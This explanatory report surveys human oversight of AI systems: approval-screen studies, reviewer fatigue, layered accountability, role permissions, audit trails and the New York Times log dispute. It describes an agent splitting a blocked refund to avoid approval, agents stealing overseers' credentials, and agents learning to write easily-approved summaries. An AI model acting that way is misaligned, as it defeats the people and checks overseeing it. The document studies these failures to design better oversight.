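Operators can read every word of a request and still approve something dangerous when the request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the information on the approval screen. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%). With the fullest display, organised around the consequences of the action, they approved 29 of 120 (24.2%). With the same facts in a plain chronological log, they approved 39, and the difference between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the layout mattered less, if at all. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

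The same problem appears in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

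In a third experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of the 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond what the agent should have done. Across the three experiments, people approved between 24% and 86% of bad requests. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, but a range this wide suggests that a detection rate depends on the screen and the kind of case as well as the person, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of the person's diligence.

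A supervisor can also reduce the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has approved 300 harmless requests before a malicious one appears. The second reviewer is more likely to approve the malicious request, so sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only the riskiest. The safest number depends on how quickly reviewers tire. Planting test cases at different points in a shift would help measure this.

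### Testing staff fairly

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring operators is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data for performance reviews. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a hospital rewards long review times, radiologists can leave scans open while they do something else. Planted errors are harder to game, but operators may learn to recognise them and alert each other.

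Secrecy is the main ethical difficulty. Anthropic's testers had signed up for a study and knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, whereas a radiologist at work hasn't agreed to be evaluated this way. A hospital can address much of this difficulty by telling staff that it plants cases, what it does with the results and who sees them, without revealing which cases are planted. It should also decide in advance what happens when someone misses a planted case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a rotation to other work or retraining.

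Ranking individuals on a few cases would be unfair as well as unpleasant. Suppose 20 radiologists all have a true detection rate of 60%, and each receives ten planted errors. The chance that at least one of them catches three or fewer is about two in three. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would probably be punishing bad luck. Pooled results avoid this problem and are enough to reveal a poor screen or an excessive workload. Individual results are worth acting on once each radiologist has been tested on many more cases, and a hospital cannot then responsibly ignore one who misses most errors.

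### Why attention and skill decline

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI system weakens the skills oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare case the machine cannot handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline can in turn change how the AI system behaves. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

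Their position paper reports no new experiment. It draws on self-reports from developers and research into other kinds of automation, which are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a figure from medicine. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

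Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They recommend regular practice without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. A supervisor can also use planted cases to find out which of these is needed. If radiologists catch errors at nine in the morning but miss similar ones at five in the afternoon, they need breaks. If they miss errors all day, and miss the same bleeds when they read without the tool, breaks will not help and they probably need practice.

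Operators also need a reason to keep looking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three people from psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which allows less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI graded poorly, or to make sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. The researchers identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and the AI. They based 12 design considerations on these needs and on theory about what makes work satisfying.

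*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study that tried out some of these ideas in a real job, with eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of the conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. After six weeks, seven of the eight tutors said it was unclear whether their comments had any effect. In week nine the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written so far.

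Tutors liked the filter and the sharing, and most reported a greater sense of mastery. But at the end all eight still asked whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact "is not an interface problem but an oversight problem". The study is small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, so it cannot show what would have happened if their comments had changed the assistant every week. It does support telling operators what happened after they overrode or escalated a case, which is fairly easy to do. Without that feedback, a radiologist who has reported 20 discrepancies has little reason to report another.

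The tutors also did not know how the assistant was supposed to behave, a problem that affects every measure in this section. One realised that they had judged the same behaviour a fault in one chat and the opposite in another. Somebody on the teaching staff had to decide, for instance, how much of a solution the assistant may give away, and changing what tutors saw on screen would not have settled that. Until then, a supervisor could not tell from disagreement between tutors who was paying attention. The supervisor could not have planted known errors either, because nobody had settled what counted as an error.

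### Do people check less when somebody else is checking?

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. If operators check less carefully because a supervisor and an auditor will review the work after them, a longer oversight chain could catch fewer errors than a shorter one.

In theory, a second checker helps a great deal. If two people each independently catch a share p of the errors, together they catch 1 − (1 − p)², so two people who each catch 70% would together catch 91%. They would catch fewer if either relied on the other.

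Cymek used two experiments with simulated mammograms to test whether people search less carefully when they share the task. In each, about 20 people searched the images alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. The people who went first did not slacken in either experiment, even though they knew that somebody would check after them. The people who went second also kept up their effort when they could not see the first person's marks, but when they could see them, they searched for less time than the first person and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone. In the fourth block of images, pairs found about 70% of the targets without shared marks and 67% with them.

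Earlier work that Cymek reviews mostly agrees. In a study of quality control in a simulated chemical plant, the second checker checked much less after learning that the first was reliable, while the first kept up the same effort. A supervisor or second reader who sees an operator's approval before looking at the case is therefore the person in the oversight chain most likely to check less. A simple precaution is to hide the approval until the second reader has decided. In Cymek's experiments this made little difference to how many targets the pair found, but it gives the supervisor an independent judgement to compare with the operator's.

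Two people monitoring a system together may check less carefully if they are assessed only as a pair. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had participants cross-check an automated system alongside other tasks. People who shared the job with a partner and expected feedback only on the pair's performance found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even combined, the pair did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. These were laboratory tasks with little at stake, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital, but shared credit is easy to avoid.

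### Extra layers and diluted responsibility

Critics of layered oversight can accept these results and still object that more layers leave nobody responsible. The hiring case from Gaube and colleagues shows how this could happen. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager is supposed to judge whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician watches how the system performs across groups, and compliance officers assess reports of unfairness. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and may lower their scores.

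If such an applicant gets a low score, the manager may rely on the technician's dashboard, while the technician may assume the manager has listened to the recording. The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the scoring at their own discretion, so each could wait for the other to act.

This problem is harder in public services. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2022), in *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, point out that hierarchical teams often make the important decisions in education, benefits and child welfare. Theories of human oversight usually assume one expert who steps in at the critical moment. If a caseworker, a team leader and a panel each contribute to a decision about a child, it is not obvious whose failure to question the AI system's advice should count.

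The best solution is to give each layer different work and make one person responsible for each decision. In the hiring case, the manager would be responsible for deciding whether to rely on a particular applicant's score, and would have to listen to the recording whenever the software flagged a poor transcript. The technician would be responsible for deciding whether to keep the scoring running, and would compare error rates across groups every week. Neither could rely on the other's check as a substitute, because they would be checking different things. A team can discuss a case together, as long as the record names the person who made the final decision. Mitchell and colleagues add that whoever checks an output should not benefit from its approval. A hiring manager under pressure to fill posts quickly does benefit, which is one reason for somebody else to check a sample of the manager's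 decisions.

Naming an owner can also create a scapegoat. In its *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, EDPS (2025) warns that organisations should not add a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The Dutch authority says that organisations must not make the person who assesses individual outputs responsible for the whole process. People must therefore be accountable for what they have the power to change. The radiologist can answer for dismissing a visible flag, but if the rota allowed 15 seconds a scan, the clinical lead who approved it has to answer for the time limit.

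## How can one system give each role its own view and powers?

If people should answer only for what they can change, each person's access to the software has to match their job. One way to arrange this is to write every event once to a shared store, compute a separate view for each role, and set permissions role by role. For the head-scan tool, it would work like this:

1. The AI tool, the radiologist's viewer and the settings page each send an event to the store when something happens, for example when the tool scores a scan or a radiologist signs a report. The store adds a number, a time and the identity of the person or program responsible.
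2. Nobody edits an event afterwards. A radiologist who picked the wrong reason for an override adds a correction that points to the original entry.
3. A program computes the views. The radiologist's view gathers the events of one open case, the safety officer's counts events across cases, and the auditor's lists everything that happened in a past case, with the settings in force at the time.
4. The store checks the permissions of whoever makes each request, so security does not depend on hiding a button on a screen.

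Separate records for each role would soon disagree. The viewer might count an override when the radiologist clicks, and the dashboard only when the radiologist signs the report. If all three roles share one store, an auditor can recompute the safety officer's totals from the original events. But an event that was never recorded is missing from all three views, which is one reason to have a second writer keep a separate record.

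### A design for medication instructions

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe a system with a similar structure. A language model writes medication instructions for patients, including those with cognitive disabilities or low vision, to read after a consultation. Automated checks score each text for readability, faithfulness to its source and factual consistency. If a score is too low, if a dose contradicts the patient's medication data, or if a safety warning is missing, the software holds the text back until a person has reviewed it.

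The design separates intervention, supervision and governance. Reviewers intervene by approving, rejecting or editing a single text and giving their reasons. Supervisors track escalation rates and types of failure over time, and treat repeated overrides of the same kind as a sign that the system is drifting. Governance means turning these findings into new rules, prompts and thresholds. Reviewers' comments and check results include the ID of the requirement they concern, so an auditor could trace a rejected sentence to the rule it broke and any later changes to that rule.

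Jerry and colleagues built the pipeline but report no user study, and they have not yet tested how well the automated scores match people's judgements. It is therefore unknown whether reviewers catch more errors with this design. The design also lacks an independent auditor. The same group, "system owners and governance", tunes the thresholds and reviews the audit logs, so someone who set a threshold badly could also be the person reviewing the consequences.

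### Who may do what?

The hospital can avoid this by giving the auditor a separate account and putting the store in the hands of a records custodian, someone outside the radiology department who runs it but does not use the tool. The AI tool may add events but not change or delete them. The other permissions could look like this:

| Power | Operator | Supervisor | Auditor | Records custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
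| Read | Their own cases and those patients' histories | Totals; single cases after giving a reason | Everything within the audit's scope, including supervisors' actions | Event numbers, times and types, but no medical content |
| Annotate | Reasons for overrides | Notes on incidents and changes | Only in a separate audit file | Notices of holds and deletions |
| Approve | Single outputs | Changes to settings | Nothing | Access requests from auditors |
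| Pause | The output they are working on | The tool, for some or all patients | Nothing, but may ask for a pause | Nothing |
| Reconfigure | Nothing | Thresholds, scope and staffing | Nothing | Storage settings |
| Export | One patient's report, for treatment | Totals without names | Records within scope, with a log of each copy | Records that a court or regulator demands |
| Delete | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, but may block a deletion | Expired records, with a second person's agreement |

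The auditor's access is read-only mainly to protect the evidence. If auditors could edit records, anyone who disliked a finding could accuse them of tampering. Because auditors also cannot pause the tool, they never have to review the results of their own orders. Read-only access also limits the damage from a stolen password, because the thief could copy records but not alter them. However, an auditor who discovers a continuing danger must call the clinical lead, which takes some time. Auditors also need to be able to block deletions, which changes no records but prevents evidence from expiring during the audit.

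The custodian should create the auditor's account, and the auditor should query the store directly rather than have to ask the radiology department for its records. If the department ran the searches, it would learn which cases were under scrutiny and could delay or narrow the results.

The store must also record what supervisors and auditors do. If the clinical lead raises the alarm threshold from 50% to 60% in May, an auditor needs a record of the change to understand why a scan with a 55% probability of a bleed was not highlighted in June. Auditors read private medical files and could copy them or leak the findings, so somebody outside the department, such as the board's audit committee, should review the log of their access. Radiology managers should not see this log during an audit, because it would reveal which cases the auditor had opened.

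Giving each role its own view and powers depends on knowing who did what. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a data service in which an agent's requests carry the identity of the person it is working for. The agent can read only what that person can, and the log names the person instead of a shared account. However, work stops when the person lacks a permission that the shared account had. An agent that books operating theatres at night would need an emergency way to get access, with a record of who used it, why, and what follow-up is required.

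### One override in three views

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon the tool gives a scan a 22% probability of a bleed, well below the threshold. The radiologist sees a small bleed anyway, overrides the output, selects "missed finding" as the reason and messages the neurosurgeon. The store receives events for the tool's score, the display of the scan, the override and the message, and each role sees something different:

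- **The radiologist** sees the case marked as a bleed, without the tool's draft text. The neurosurgeon's reply appears there when it arrives.
- **The safety officer** sees the week's count of overrides for this type of scanner rise from 19 to 20. The patient's and radiologist's names are hidden.
- **The auditor** sees nothing that day, because no audit is open. If the family complains in December, the auditor can list the events in order, with the tool's version, the threshold in force and the exact times.

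The auditor may care most about a 40-minute gap between the override and the message. The radiologist did not need a timer on the screen, and the safety officer's weekly totals would not show the gap.

### An escalation up and a change back down

In the earlier scanner example, the safety officer investigates when errors reach 20 in a week. The officer gives a reason for opening the 20 cases, finds that most are small bleeds the tool has missed since Tuesday's software update, and escalates the problem to the clinical lead.

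Jarmak lists what an escalation needs: a named person to decide, the evidence, the available verdicts, whatever is on hold in the meantime, and the event that restarts it. Without these, "a flag is only a notification". Here, the clinical lead uses the 20 cases to decide whether to continue, restrict or suspend the tool. AI readings from this type of scanner stay on hold until the lead signs a decision. The hospital should also set a deadline and decide what happens if nobody answers. The safer default is to leave the readings off, because the radiologists can work without them.

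The lead suspends the tool for this type of scanner, and the store records the decision as another event. The radiologists' viewers must now show that there is no AI reading, because otherwise a scan without a highlight would look like an all-clear. The scans the tool has passed as clear since Tuesday, up to 400, go back in the queue for a second reading. The radiologists who reported missed bleeds get a message about the outcome. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study never got such feedback in a form that convinced them. An auditor can later follow the links from any of the 20 overrides to the lead's decision.

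Automatic escalation rules must not send people more cases than they have time to review. Jarmak points out that a false-positive rate of 1% produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions but 10,000 in a million. Before raising the threshold for review to reduce the number of alarms, supervisors should use planted cases to check that a high approval rate isn't simply due to tired reviewers.

Operators need a second way to escalate problems, one that goes straight to the auditor and does not appear in the supervisor's view, because the supervisor may be causing the problem. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser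 who escalated this would have been complaining to the manager responsible.

### Testing whether the powers are real

A permissions table needs to be tested to show whether the system enforces it. Jarmak built an approval queue to hold an agent's actions until a person decided on them, but an audit later found that some scripts skipped the queue when a component was missing. Jarmak proposes a two-pass accountability check to find faults like this.

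In the first pass, testers choose a real action for each role that the organisation holds accountable. Using the role's ordinary login, not an administrator's, they try to reject the action, change its scope, stop it, inspect the evidence, start a recovery and, if the role is meant to have that power, reverse the result. They also note the point after which it is too late to intervene. In the hospital, they might find that suspending the tool removes its highlights but does not stop it from reordering the queue of scans, or that the clinical lead can cancel an agent's theatre booking but cannot recall a message to the surgeon. If a role lacks a power it needs, the organisation must either grant that power or give the responsibility to someone who already has it. Jarmak advises testing approval gates in a contained environment, where a failed stop does no harm.

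In the second pass, testers interview users, operators, reviewers and system owners. They ask what people think the system is allowed to do, who could have stopped a particular action, and whom they would call if that person were away. Testers then compare the answers with the written policy and with traces of what happened. The interviews should reveal problems that the login test misses, such as a working pause button that nobody on the night shift knows they are allowed to press. Testers repeat the first pass when permissions or software change, and the second when users or procedures change.

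Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence behind the check is thin. It consists of a conceptual paper about responsibility and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and neither concerns software delivery. Jarmak cites no comparison between organisations that ran the check and those that did not. But the first pass needs little outside evidence, because a login that fails to stop the tool in a fair test directly shows a fault.

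The auditor's login needs a different test, because auditors are not supposed to stop or reverse anything. Testers should confirm that the login can open every record within the audit's scope, then use it to try to edit an event, pause the tool and read a case outside that scope. All three attempts should fail.

Organisations should also test the software that enforces the permissions. This software works best outside the agent's control. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a separate layer that checks a robot's actions and lets people override them. Across 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. It still let some dangerous behaviour through, and a real robot might be harder to control than a simulated one.

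### Attacks on the oversight system

A shared store gives attackers a single valuable target. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analyse human oversight as if it were an ordinary computer application. Their model has five levels of privilege, from lowest to highest: external advisers (who have no rights in the system), users, the AI system, overseers, and the overseers' managers. It has three entry points: the users' login, the overseers' login and the managers' access.

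The overseers' login is an obvious target because overseers can intervene in the AI system. Somebody who stole the clinical lead's password could switch a faulty tool back on, and the log would name the lead. Ditz and colleagues add that an AI agent could find and use an overseer's credentials if its tools were poorly secured. Attackers could also bribe or threaten an overseer. In each case, anyone who can alter the log files can hide what happened, which is a strong reason to let nobody edit recorded events. Attackers could also flood the oversight software with traffic to stop anyone from intervening, so the hospital needs a way to switch off the tool even when the store is down.

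The model includes no auditor. Adding one would create another login that can read many patients' records, and so another way for data to leak. Read-only access does not prevent this, so large exports should need a second person's approval. Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, intrusion detection, staff training, secure whistleblowing channels and regular simulated attacks. They describe this list as a minimum, and did not test a real installation.

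### Private data about customers and staff

Data can also reach people who have permission to read it but whom the customer never expected to see it. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Checking an AI system's work often means reading somebody's private information. The hospital can reduce this by hiding patients' names from supervisors, who mostly need totals, and by showing auditors only the cases they are examining.

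The store also holds a detailed record of how each radiologist works, including every override and how long each scan was open. EDPS warns that operators can exercise real control only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for overriding the system. A manager who could rank radiologists by override rate might discourage them from overriding, which the hospital depends on them to do. The supervisor's view should therefore show pooled figures by default, and reveal individual results only for a purpose that staff know about. Auditors need names because they have to check whether the person who made a decision had the authority to make it. Radiologists should be able to read their own records and add comments, since a long gap in the log may have an innocent explanation.

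### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Deleting records protects privacy, but somebody may need them later as evidence. This conflict reached a US court after the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. ChatGPT's logs could show whether the chatbot had reproduced those articles, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

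In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused a request from the Times and other publishers to preserve all the logs. The judge asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May the judge ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

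The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI does not store. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain what followed in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Within days the judge declined to reconsider the order, because it was too early to decide whether it was proportionate. On 9 October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and to continue preserving data from certain accounts. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored logs.

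The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025 OpenAI was appealing an order to produce 20 million conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of withholding datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They also alleged that it had deleted conversations and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

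The publishers, who are opponents in a lawsuit rather than auditors, had to rely on the company under scrutiny to tell them what it could search. The auditor's direct login is meant to prevent such dependence. The case also shows why it is useful to suspend deletion selectively. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A hospital with such controls could preserve the 400 scans from its faulty week and keep deleting other records on schedule.

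### Redaction, summaries, time limits and keys

Redaction means removing identifying details before somebody reads a record. Stuckey, writing for OpenAI, says the company was removing personal information from the chats. But according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the sample it produced in December 2025 allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it "unusable". An auditor of the head-scan tool can usually do without the patient's name, but needs to know about earlier brain surgery, which makes the tool less reliable. It is better to redact each role's view than the stored record, because the custodian can then reveal a missing detail if it turns out to matter.

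Summaries expose less than full records and give supervisors most of what they need, but they are a weak substitute for records when people disagree about what happened. According to Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections*, OpenAI says it offered the publishers targeted searches and high-level usage data instead of full chats, and that they refused. If OpenAI had run those searches, the publishers would have had to trust its choice of search terms and its counting. An auditor can use summaries to choose which cases to examine, but should compute the summaries independently.

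Time-limited access gives the auditor a login that opens certain cases for, say, 30 days. This prevents forgotten accounts from staying open and gives a thief less time to use a stolen password. When the login expires, the auditor still has any exported copies, so auditors should work inside the store where possible. If an audit overruns, the custodian should decide whether to extend access, because the department under review has an interest in refusing.

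Separate keys help most with deletion. The hospital can encrypt each patient's images and text with that patient's own key, and use a different key for the event numbers, times, versions and actions. To delete a patient's content, the custodian destroys that patient's key. This makes every encrypted copy of the content unreadable, including backups, while the record of who did what remains readable. An auditor could still establish that a radiologist overrode the tool, but no longer whether the radiologist was right. The remaining entries may also count as personal data, and losing a key by accident destroys evidence as completely as deleting it on purpose.

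A more radical answer is to keep less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much. Nobody can steal a record that does not exist, or obtain it through a court. This is a good argument for casual chats, but if a hospital kept no records, a family asking why nobody acted on a brain bleed would have nothing to examine. So the hospital has to keep such records for some time. It should set up separate keys before the tool goes into use, because any unencrypted copies made earlier would remain readable after it destroyed a key.

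## What must a decision record contain for an auditor to query it?

An organisation can keep every log for years and still struggle to answer a simple question about one decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was live that day, what settings it had and who approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and emails, or was never kept.

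An auditor needs records that are more regular than most log entries, which programmers write to help them fix faults and which hold whatever seemed useful at the time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that every decision should produce one record, with the same fields each time. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) contrasts a log entry showing that a summarising tool ran at 10:15 with a decision record showing why the software chose that tool and which rules excluded the alternatives.

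### Earlier work on reviewable decisions

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the idea of judging a decision by its records from English administrative law, which governs how courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges mostly review how an official reached a decision, rather than whether it was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias, and did not hand the whole decision to somebody else. A court could check most of this for an automated decision without knowing how the model works internally, but it would need to see what data went in, what came out and what people did with the output.

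Cobbe and her co-authors want records of commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating those decisions afterwards. They insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. But they warn against recording everything, since an auditor given too much may never find what matters. They ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need and understandable to the people who will use them.

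*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed recording the chain of data that leads to a decision and the effects that follow from it. The paper mainly addresses systems that pass data between several organisations, where each organisation usually can't see what happens to the data after handing it over. An investigator who finds a faulty input can use this record to look for the decisions that relied on it.

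Ojewale and colleagues add people's decisions to the same trail. When someone approves a new version or waives a rule, the software stores an event with that person's name, their reasons and any conditions. Organisations can also set requirements for the trail, such as an approval before any deployment is complete. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that this takes little extra code.

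### A refund record and four queries

Take an online shop whose agent pays refunds. Under the shop's rule REF-3, the agent may pay up to £200 by itself, but an operator must approve any larger refund before the agent pays it. One decision record might look like this (all details are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision | R-1047 |
| Requested by | Customer 2093, in support case 8812 |
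| Decided by | Refund agent, version 3.2, at the request of the support agent |
| Documents used | Order 55120; returns policy, version 7; photo of a cracked screen |
| Rule applied | REF-3, version 2 |
| Approval | M. Osei, 14 October, 10:39, for up to £350 |
| Action | Pay £340 to the original card |
| Outcome | Payment completed, 14 October, 10:42 |

The record leaves out the model's reasoning. An auditor might like to read it, but none of the queries below depends on it. In November, the auditor's software lists the main fields of six such records:

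| Decision | Paid | Amount | Approved | Returns policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1031 | 3 October, 09:15 | £45 | Not required | Version 6 |
| R-1038 | 8 October, 16:20 | £260 | 8 October, 16:11 | Version 6 |
| R-1047 | 14 October, 10:42 | £340 | 14 October, 10:39 | Version 7 |
| R-1052 | 19 October, 13:05 | £410 | 19 October, 15:30 | Version 7 |
| R-1060 | 27 October, 11:48 | £220 | None | Version 7 |
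| R-1066 | 2 November, 10:10 | £80 | Not required | Version 7 |

The auditor then runs four queries:

1. Find decision R-1047. The software searches by decision number and opens the full record above.
2. Find all refunds above £200 last month. The amount and payment date pick out R-1038, R-1047, R-1052 and R-1060.
3. Find refunds that lacked prior approval. Of those four, R-1060 had no approval, and an operator approved R-1052 more than two hours after the agent had paid it.
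4. Find every decision that used version 7 of the returns policy. Suppose the shop discovers that version 7 mistakenly gave customers 60 days to return goods instead of 30. The query finds R-1047, R-1052, R-1060 and R-1066, which somebody now has to check.

Many systems could support the first two queries. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026), for instance, describes negotiating agents whose records can be searched for one decision or for all decisions in a period. The third query is harder because the software has to compare two times within each record, and the fourth because it has to search a list of documents. The fourth also depends on the version number, because if the records named only "returns policy", the query would return all six refunds.

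The fourth query finds refunds that may be wrong but can't confirm that they are. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a trail of events shows the order of the events, not which ones caused others. The agent read version 7 before it paid R-1066, but if that customer returned the goods within a week, the mistake made no difference.

The approval column uses "None" and "Not required" instead of a blank, because a blank could also mean that the software failed to save the approval. Tallam asks for records that let an auditor tell a missing record from an action that never took place. The shop's software must also fill in the column from what the operator did. If it wrote "approved" automatically because the procedure requires approval, the third query would never find anything.

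### Deleting one field

Suppose the shop had stored only the operator's name for each approval, not the time. The first, second and fourth queries would give the same results, but the third would find only R-1060, which nobody approved. The other three large refunds would each have an operator's name beside them, so the auditor couldn't tell that R-1052 was approved too late.

An auditor cannot tell from these records whether the shop followed its rule, because they omit the approval time. Suppose Osei approved R-1047 at 10:39 on 14 October, before the payment at 10:42. The shop then followed its rule. If Osei instead approved it at 11:15, the shop broke the rule, but the records would be identical. Logging more events would help only if at least one of them showed whether the approval or the payment came first.

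*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking such a rule against a record has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. The paper's general proposition is that a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that none of the relevant entries contains, however many events the system logged.

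Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the entries together supply every field it requires, so the proof only has to show that one field is missing from all of them. They admit that this is "not a deep result", and the definition is slightly too strict. It would make even R-1060 undecidable without an approval time, although a large refund that nobody approved plainly broke the rule.

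In practice the auditor would look for the missing time elsewhere. Osei may have approved the refund by clicking a button in a chat program that keeps its own log. The proposition applies only when no available entry has the field, so the audit can still succeed if a second source has it. But the auditor has to know the source exists and get access to it before it expires.

### The five dimensions of an auditable agent

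Nian and colleagues say an agent needs five dimensions before anyone can audit it, one of which is rule checking. They derive these from the parts of a complete audit finding: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each dimension has two metrics.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
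| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the system complied? | Share of rules that are decidable from the record; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
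| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

Suppose that to pay one refund, the agent reads the order, reads the returns policy, asks for approval, makes the payment and emails the customer. If the log contains four of these five actions, the first metric is 80%. If each entry should have four fields but has only two, the second is 50%. The two can differ widely. A log that lists every call to the payment tool but omits the amounts and recipients would score 100% for actions, although an auditor could learn very little from it.

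Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the record includes retries, approvals and handovers between agents, which ordinary logs often omit. Suppose the agent tries to pay £340, the software blocks the payment for lack of approval, and the agent then pays the customer £170 twice. Each payment is under the limit, so the second and third queries find neither. The blocked attempt would show that the agent split the payment, but only if the log kept it. The dimension's first metric is the share of a run's phases that the record covers. A record that covers nine of ten phases scores 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. The second metric, the length of the gap, distinguishes these cases.

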